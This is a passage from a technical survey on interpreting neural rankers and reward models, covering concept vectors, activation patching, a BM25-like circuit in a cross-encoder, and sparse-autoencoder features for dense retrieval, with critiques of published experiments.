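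The vectors may not represent the concepts they are named after. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet both vectors raise Skywork's score by similar amounts, perhaps because both capture something the positive examples share, such as better writing. When Nadaf tested edited answers directly, Skywork gave higher scores to the hedged version than the confident one and to the short version than the long one, contrary to the signs of the confidence and verbosity slopes. This is weak evidence because each test had only two or three pairs, but it is a reason to test the vectors on more edited answers before relying on them.

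### Directions that detect a concept but barely affect the output

At earlier layers, a push may fade before it reaches the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured this in four generative language models, with 50 concepts such as expressions of trust. They write the effect of a small push on the probability of the concept's words as the product of three factors:

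- Capacity is how much the push changes the output at all.
- Responsiveness is how much room the context leaves for the concept. It is low when the concept's words are almost impossible or almost certain.
- Alignment is how well the change in output favours the concept's words over others. (In *reward-lens*, the same term means similarity to the scoring head.)

Low capacity reduced the effect of changing a concept direction by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect. Capacity was concentrated in effectively 23 to 47 of several thousand directions, depending on the model. Vectors learned as a difference of averages had 90% more capacity than random directions, but those from linear probes had only 38% more. A probe's vector may therefore point largely along directions that help detect a concept but hardly affect the output.

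To correct this, Shafran and Geva confined each probe to the 128 directions with the most capacity. They scored the steered text for fluency and presence of the concept. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 118% for Gemma, 57% for Qwen, 23% for Mistral and 17% for Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The confined probes often did about as well as the plain difference of averages, so analysts who already use that method have less to gain.

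The idea needs adapting for rankers, because a ranker outputs one score instead of thousands of word probabilities. Just before a linear head, only the direction of the head's weights affects the score, so a probe confined to that direction would be the same for every concept. In a dot-product dual encoder, the directions that affect a document's score are those that occur in query embeddings. In the earlier example, the third number recorded instructions but was zero in every query, so a confined probe would have to ignore it. The probe would then detect instructions only if the first two numbers also contained some trace of them.

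### Copying activations between documents

Researchers can use activation patching to change a ranker's activations without a concept vector. They run the network on two texts that differ in one respect, copy one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measure how much the score changes. In *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024), Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff applied this method to term frequency, the number of times a query word occurs in a document. The ranker was TAS-B, a dual encoder with 6 layers of 12 attention heads.

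In one experiment, researchers added a query word to the end of one copy of a document and the filler word "a" to the end of another. They then patched attention heads one at a time, replacing a head's output for the second copy with its output for the first. If the first copy scores 84 and the second 80, and patching a head raises the second score to 83, that head recovers (83 − 80) / (84 − 80), or 75%, of the difference. Four heads recovered noticeably more than the others. Information about the query word was mainly at its occurrences in early layers and moved to the [CLS] token in the last ones.

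Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025), in *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, found the same four heads. But when they put the word at the start of the document instead of the end, three of the four had the lowest effects of any head. In Spanish and Chinese, the information took a similar route through the tokens, but no individual heads stood out. No comparable heads emerged for document length either. The four heads therefore seem to handle a particular arrangement of English text rather than term frequency in general.

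*Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* found that the original code put the filler word in the wrong place. After the correction, three attention heads remained, and their effect became negative when the word came first. The study also added the same word repeatedly. Another occurrence lowered the score instead of raising it in about 8% of cases after one addition and 39% after ten. The researchers excluded these cases before looking for heads, so the results apply only to documents for which the ranker behaves as expected.

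The *reward-lens* library compares patching with a calculation based on the scoring head. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The outputs of all these blocks add up to the final activation, so the dot product of one block's output with the head's weights is that block's share of the score. Nadaf ranked 64 blocks by this share and by the effect of patching them, using one pair of answers for each of three categories. The correlation between the two rankings averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For one Skywork pair, the last feed-forward block contributed the most, at 5.6 points, but patching it did almost nothing, while patching the first feed-forward block changed the score by 30 points.

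Nadaf's explanation is that other parts of the network compensate when a late block changes. That can't account for the last block, because only normalisation and the scoring head come after it. A likelier cause is that the library copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer. Only the last token determines the score, and if the preferred answer is longer, that token keeps its own activation. In the first block, the same procedure gives each word the activation of an unrelated word. The disagreement may therefore come largely from how the library matches positions. It is not direct evidence about concept vectors, which this comparison did not include.

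### A computation resembling BM25

Path patching also shows which components pass information to each other. The researcher patches one component, lets only a chosen later component respond, and holds everything else fixed. With this method, Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Pathway to Relevance*, traced how a 12-layer MiniLM cross-encoder combines traditional matching signals into a score. An earlier version of the paper, *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, gives these steps:

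1. Thirteen attention heads in the first nine layers match query words with identical or similar words in the document. Their strength also reflects repetition and document length.
2. Two heads, one in the ninth layer and one in the tenth, spread information about the rarer query words across the whole query.
3. Four heads near the output collect the matches into [CLS]. One attends mostly to rare query words, and another mostly to common ones.

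When the researchers replaced the outputs of the thirteen matching heads with their averages, the mean score of documents containing an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4.

One part of this computation is a direction that tracks word rarity. The network stores a starting vector for every word, and a word's value along the strongest direction in that table has a correlation of −0.71 with its rarity. To test whether the ranker uses this direction, the researchers took queries such as "computer science department number" and documents that only repeated one query word. Shifting the vector for "computer" along the direction to make the word look rarer mostly raised the score of "computer computer computer", and shifting it the other way mostly lowered the score. The trend reversed over parts of the range, so the direction controls the score only within limits. This experiment is closer to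 a concept-vector test than patching is, because it changes a direction with a known meaning in a ranker, though the documents were nothing like real ones.

To test how much of the ranker's behavior the account explains, they fitted linear formulas that predict its score from the matching strengths and word rarities. Across 12 collections, the formulas' predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ranker's actual scores, compared with 0.46 for BM25. A correlation of 0.84 leaves about 30% of the variation unexplained. Some of this may come from the feed-forward blocks, which the analysis did not cover.

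### When activations leave their normal range

The main objection to these experiments is that a large change can produce activations that no real text would. The later layers never learned to process such activations, so the resulting score may not reflect how the ranker treats ordinary documents. In generative models, the damage is visible in the output. Shafran and Geva found that large changes made the text less fluent. When fluency stayed at about 80% of the maximum, 94.5% of the total increase in word probabilities went to words that were already among the most likely 2.5%. Such damage isn't visible in a ranker's output, which is a plausible-looking number whatever happens inside the model.

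Removing a concept can also push activations far from their usual values. If activations average 5 along a concept vector with a standard deviation of 1, setting that component to zero moves a typical activation by five standard deviations. Setting it to the average also removes the differences between documents along the vector, but moves the activations less.

Small steps reduce the risk. An analyst can try several step lengths and check that the effect grows steadily, without jumps or reversals. The distance from the comparison set to the concept set, suggested earlier as a step length, can serve as the upper limit. If the change is made just before a linear head, there are no later layers it could disrupt, so the only concern is whether the step is a realistic size.

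Steering along random directions tests whether the ranker would react to any change at all. In one check on 38 queries, RankSteer's learned directions raised nDCG by 0.013, while random ones lowered it by 0.001. But steering subtracts a share of the activation's existing component along the chosen direction, and an activation with 4,096 entries has almost no component along a random direction. Random steering reduced the variance of the activations by only 0.2%, compared with 10.6% for the learned directions. Its lack of effect is unsurprising because it changed the activations much less.

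Wang and colleagues therefore added a control of matched size, which pulled all activations towards their average. It reduced the variance by 12% and lowered nDCG by 0.002, so shrinking the activations does not always improve the ranking. However, pulling everything evenly towards the average tends to preserve the order, so the control was unlikely to change nDCG much. A harder test would use random directions along which the activations vary as much as along the learned ones.

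The *reward-lens* library includes a direct check, although Nadaf reports no results from it. It measures how far a patched activation lies from the average of normal ones, relative to their usual spread in each direction, and flags distances above 2. But if activations are normally distributed with 4,096 independent entries, an ordinary one already lies at a distance of about 64, the square root of 4,096, so the check would flag it too. An analyst should first measure the distances for unaltered texts not used to calculate the average and spread, then flag only interventions that produce larger distances.

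## Finding concepts without choosing them in advance

All the methods described so far measure properties that someone thought to look for. If a ranker favours pages that mention prices and nobody collects a concept set for prices, no concept vector will reveal it. Some researchers therefore first derive directions or groups from the network's activations and then work out what each one means.

### Clustering pieces of images

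For image classifiers, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, introduced a method called ACE. Kim, who had proposed concept vectors, was one of the team. To explain a class such as "police van", ACE goes through these steps:

1. Take 50 pictures of police vans and cut each one into 15, then 50, then 80 segments. The pieces range from patches of texture to whole objects.
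2. Bring each segment up to the network's input size and record its activations at a late layer.
3. Group the segments into 25 clusters by their activations. Keep the 40 segments nearest to the centre of each cluster, and drop clusters that come from only one or a few pictures.
4. Treat each remaining cluster as a concept set and rank the clusters by TCAV score.

For police vans, the tyres and police lettering mattered but the asphalt did not. For basketball, the jerseys mattered more than the ball. The researchers then looked at 50 training pictures and found a jersey in 48. An analyst choosing concepts in advance would probably have tested the ball and might never have thought of jerseys.

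ACE's clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants saw six segments at a time and tried to pick out the one that didn't belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's clusters and 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed less on names, and when they described a cluster in one word, 56% on average chose the most common word or a synonym. ACE also returned separate concepts for wavy, calm and shiny sea, all with high TCAV scores.

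Ghorbani's team left text for future work because images are easy to divide into meaningful units. A picture of a tyre is still recognisable without the rest of the van, but a sentence such as "It must reach us by then" loses most of its meaning outside its passage, and an official tone may not be located in any one sentence. The last step, ordering the clusters by TCAV score, would also fail in a dot-product dual encoder, because every score for a given query is either 0 or 1.

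### Splitting an embedding into features

A sparse autoencoder avoids the need to cut up the text, because it works on the finished embedding. It is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The idea behind it is that a network can represent more concepts than its embeddings have numbers, by giving the concepts overlapping directions and using only a few of them for any one text. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature. A common version works as follows:

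1. The encoder multiplies the embedding by learned weights, which gives one number, the activation, for every feature.
2. The autoencoder keeps the largest activations, for example the top 64, and sets the rest to zero.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining activation by its feature's direction and adds up the results, plus a fixed offset.
4. Training adjusts the weights and directions until this sum is as close as possible to the original embedding, on average over many texts.

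Training uses no labels, so the features are identified only by number. To name one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model what those texts have in common.

Suppose a ranker's embeddings have three numbers and the dictionary has six features, of which the autoencoder keeps three. A guide to filing tax returns lies at (3.1, 1.6, 0.8). The encoder gives it activations of 3, 1, 1, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5, and only the first three survive. Their directions are (1, 0, 0), which the language model has named "instructions", (0, 1, 0), named "income tax", and (0, 0.6, 0.8), named "official forms". Leaving out the offset, the decoder returns (3, 1.6, 0.8), which is 0.1 short in the first number. The query, at (2, 1, 0), has activations of 2 for "instructions" and 1 for "income tax". Its dot product with the guide is 7.8, which divides up like this:

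| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| "Instructions" in both texts | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| "Income tax" in both texts | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| "Income tax" in the query and "official forms" in the guide | 1 × 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 |
| The part of the guide's embedding that the autoencoder missed | 0.2 |

The two shared features account for 7 of the 7.8. The third row arises because the directions for "income tax" and "official forms" are not at right angles, and a dictionary with more directions than the embedding has numbers always contains such overlaps. A list of shared features is therefore only an approximate explanation of the ranker's score. It becomes exact if an operator ranks by the activations alone, which would give the guide a 7, but that is a new ranker and may order documents differently.

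### Testing the names

Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, applied this method to SimLM, a dual encoder whose embeddings have 768 numbers. They trained dictionaries of 24,576 features on 8.8 million passages and half a million queries from MS MARCO. They then named the features in the version where a text activates 32 features on average. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages that activated it most and had it describe the common pattern in one to eight words.

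Before relying on the names, they checked that the features were coherent. They took the nine passages that activated a feature most, added a random passage that did not activate it, and asked GPT-4.1 mini to identify the added passage. It succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. When they tested the embedding's 768 original numbers instead, it succeeded 46% of the time. With 128 active features per text instead of 32, accuracy fell from 86% to 76%.

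Six graduate students then tested the names. In one task, they saw the names and activations of the features from one passage and had to find that passage among ten. They were right 94% of the time, but the other nine passages were random, so a rough idea of the topic was enough. In the other task, they saw the features of a query and two documents and predicted which document SimLM ranked higher. They were right 90% to 94% of the time, depending on the kind of pair. This result may not show that the names explain the ranking, because the students also saw the activations and could have compared the numbers for features that appeared in both lists without understanding the names. A second group given shuffled names would have shown how much the names contributed.

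Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, tested the names more directly in medical search. They gave a language model only a feature's name and a text, and asked how likely the text was to activate the feature. The answers had a correlation of 0.44 with the actual activations on CURE, the collection used for training, and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five other medical collections. Five medical experts did far better, classifying 27 of 30 passages correctly. But the 30 features in their test came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores in a dictionary of 3,072, so this result doesn't describe a typical feature.

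In the same study, a list of each feature's typical words predicted activations as well as the written name did, with a correlation of 0.44 on CURE. Many features may therefore represent only a vocabulary or a topic. Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Terms*, found something similar with features learned from individual token vectors. A language model classified about a third of the features as responding to a particular word, 10% to a narrow idea such as buying, and the rest to a broad topic such as archaeology. It had no category for style or tone, so any features of that kind must have been placed in one of these three.

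Such features seem to exist. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* reports features that match syntactic and pragmatic categories as well as semantic ones.

### How much of the ranking survives

An autoencoder never reproduces an embedding perfectly, and the lost information can change how documents are ranked. Park's team measured this effect with MRR@10. Each query scores 1 divided by the position of the first relevant passage, or 0 if none is in the top ten, and MRR@10 is the average of these scores. They tested both the rebuilt embeddings and a concept-based ranker that uses only the features a query and document share. The ranker's formula resembles BM25, so a shared feature counts for more when few documents have it.

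| Ranking method | 32 active features | 128 active features |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt embeddings | 0.328 | 0.371 |
| Shared features only | 0.343 | 0.368 |

The original SimLM embeddings scored 0.411 and BM25 scored 0.183. The autoencoder left 19% of the variation in the embeddings unexplained with 32 active features and 11% with 128. So an analyst has to choose between features that are easier to interpret and features that preserve more of the ranking. The concept-based ranker was most useful when the words in the query did not match those in the right passage. On 988 queries for which BM25 did not find the right passage among its first 1,000 results, the concept-based ranker scored 0.143 with 128 features, compared with 0.185 for SimLM.

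Clavié and colleagues avoided this loss when they ranked with BM25 over their token-level features. On average over 15 collections, they report an nDCG of 0.526 with features from the embedding model Nomic, compared with 0.521 for Nomic's own scores. For Contriever, a weaker model, the features reached 0.474 and the original scores 0.415.

Giving rare features more weight helps retrieval but can distort an explanation. For one passage about prices in the 1960s, the most strongly activated feature was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", at 4.94. Weighting by rarity reduced it to 0.00 because nearly every passage activates it. SimLM doesn't apply this weighting, so the feature can still affect SimLM's ranking if some documents activate it more strongly than others, but the weighted explanation would leave it out. The explanation could also leave out a general preference for one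 style of writing for the same reason.

Other teams train the autoencoder to preserve the ranking as well as the embedding. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2025), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, added a training term that keeps relevance scores close to those of the original embeddings. They report nearly the same retrieval accuracy with both the sparse features and the rebuilt embeddings. Bouchacourt and Brison instead trained on relevance labels from CURE. With 64 active features, this raised nDCG@10 on CURE from 53.1 to 57.1 (out of 100) for the retriever BGE, but lowered it on all five other collections. The gain means the autoencoder learned something about relevance that BGE's scores did not reflect, so its features explain the resulting ranker better than they explain BGE.

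### Diagnosing a wrong result

The medical ranker scores each document by the cosine similarity between its activations and the query's, so the contributions of their shared features add up exactly to the score. One query asked which laboratory tests newborns on oral retinoids need, and how often. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, and the passage with the answer ranked 23rd. The features "laboratory", "retinoids" and "surveillance" favoured the acne passage, which repeats those words. "Infant health" had an activation of 0.40 in the query and zero in the acne passage, but the other three features outweighed it. These four features made up 53% of the acne passage's score and 35% of the other's, so features that the example does not list account for much of both scores.

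A similar diagnosis by Park and colleagues is less convincing. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and missed one explaining that viruses need a living host. They attribute this to an immune-system feature that the query shares only with the wrong passage. But the right passage shares other features with the query, including one for "living". Multiplying the printed activations of the shared features gives about 35 for the right passage and 29 for the wrong one, the opposite of SimLM's order. This is only a rough check, because the printed values are weighted by rarity and cover only the strongest features.

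The example also contains two features with different numbers but the same name, "Definitions of concepts involving multiple components or functions". One is active in the query and the other in the wrong passage. If they counted as one feature, the wrong passage's total would rise to 37, higher than the correct passage's. One of the numbers may be a misprint. If not, a person who reads only the names would see a match that the calculation does not include.

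### Changing features to change the ranking

Researchers can also turn features up or down and rank the documents again. Kang and colleagues did this to favor documents that approach a subject from a particular perspective. Bouchacourt and Brison object that the numerical test of this control was circular, because it used the relevant documents to choose which features to amplify and then used the same documents to measure the improvement. This shows that the features contain information about relevance, but someone who doesn't already know which documents are relevant couldn't choose features this way.

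Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Xetrieval*, avoided this problem by choosing features on 30% of the queries and testing them on the other 70%. They scored each feature by counting the relevant query-document pairs that shared it and subtracting the number of irrelevant pairs that did. Turning down the features with the highest scores lowered ranking quality on most of seven collections, and amplifying them maintained or improved it. Amplifying an equal number of other features lowered ranking quality. The exception was a collection of tweets, whose topics may be too varied for one set of features.

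*Xetrieval* mainly aims to make faint meanings easier to find. A language model wrote a summary, a statement of purpose and a set of questions and answers for each training document. The researchers trained three small networks to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's own embedding. A feature counts as shared if it is active in the query and in either the document's embedding or one of the three predictions. For a question about Marx's theory of profit, an ordinary autoencoder found shared features such as "Detailed explanations of concepts", while the new method found "Surplus value and capitalist profit". The second name is more informative, but that feature was inactive in the document's original embedding, which the retriever uses for scoring.

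Cai and colleagues tested whether the shared features matter to the original score by editing the original document embedding. They either erased its component in the space spanned by the shared features' directions or kept only that component, then recalculated the cosine similarity with the query. Erasing the component lowered the similarity on all seven collections, and keeping only the component raised it. Both effects were larger than with an ordinary autoencoder and the same number of features. Features that were active in the document but not shared had the opposite effect.

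The direction of these changes follows largely from how the method selects features. If a query lies at (1, 0) and a document at (1, 1), their cosine similarity is 0.71, and the only feature they share points along the first coordinate. Keeping only that coordinate raises the similarity to 1, and erasing it lowers the similarity to 0, whatever the feature is named. The comparison with the ordinary autoencoder is more informative but somewhat uneven, because it matched all of that autoencoder's shared features, including weak ones, with an equal number of the strongest features from *Xetrieval*'s list. The experiment also changed each set of features as a whole, so it can't show which of the named features mattered.

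### Chosen and discovered concepts compared

The most direct comparison of the two approaches on text comes from generative models. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts were the names of features in published autoencoders for these models. For each one, the methods that need labelled examples received 72 texts with the concept and 72 without. The test set also contained harder negatives, in which a related word appears in a different sense. The average AUROC was:

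| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using the labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's name | 0.695 |

The concepts came from the autoencoders' lists, so the named features should have had an advantage. The poor result for these features suggests that many names don't fit. When the researchers ignored the names and picked whichever feature best separated the labelled examples, the AUROC rose to 0.917. The autoencoders therefore usually contained a suitable feature, often under another name. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the naming procedure, which tends to describe single tokens and miss more abstract ideas. Since word counts reached 0.914, we can learn little from this test about concepts such as tone that depend on more than vocabulary.

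They also used the directions to steer the models' writing and rated the results from 0 to 2. The difference of averages scored 0.239, the named features 0.165 and the linear probe 0.098. The probe's low score fits the earlier finding that a direction can detect a concept well and still have little effect on the output. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894, but a ranker that only embeds or scores text may not follow that request.

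A concept vector chosen in advance is the better tool for an analyst who already suspects that a ranker favours official wording. Its meaning comes from passages that anyone can read, and it divides the gap in score between two documents exactly into the concept's contribution and a remainder. But the remainder may contain a larger influence that nobody has tested.

An autoencoder can break up that remainder, but splitting a broad concept into several features makes it easy to underestimate. If instructions for cooking, software, tax and repairs each have their own feature, and each adds 0.5 to a document's lead, all four look minor beside a topic feature that adds 1, even though together they add 2. A feature's name can also suggest a concept that isn't in the text. In another of *Xetrieval*'s examples, the ordinary autoencoder found the feature "Step-by-step guides for technical tasks"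 in both a query that sets a geometry problem and a passage about a different geometry problem. The query contains no guide, so the feature may respond to mathematical or technical text in general.

An analyst can combine the two approaches by treating such a name as a hypothesis and learning an ordinary concept vector from topic-matched passages with and without step-by-step instructions. If the passages with instructions don't activate the feature more than the others do, the name is wrong. If they do, the analyst can compare the feature's direction with the concept vector to see how much of the concept the feature covers.
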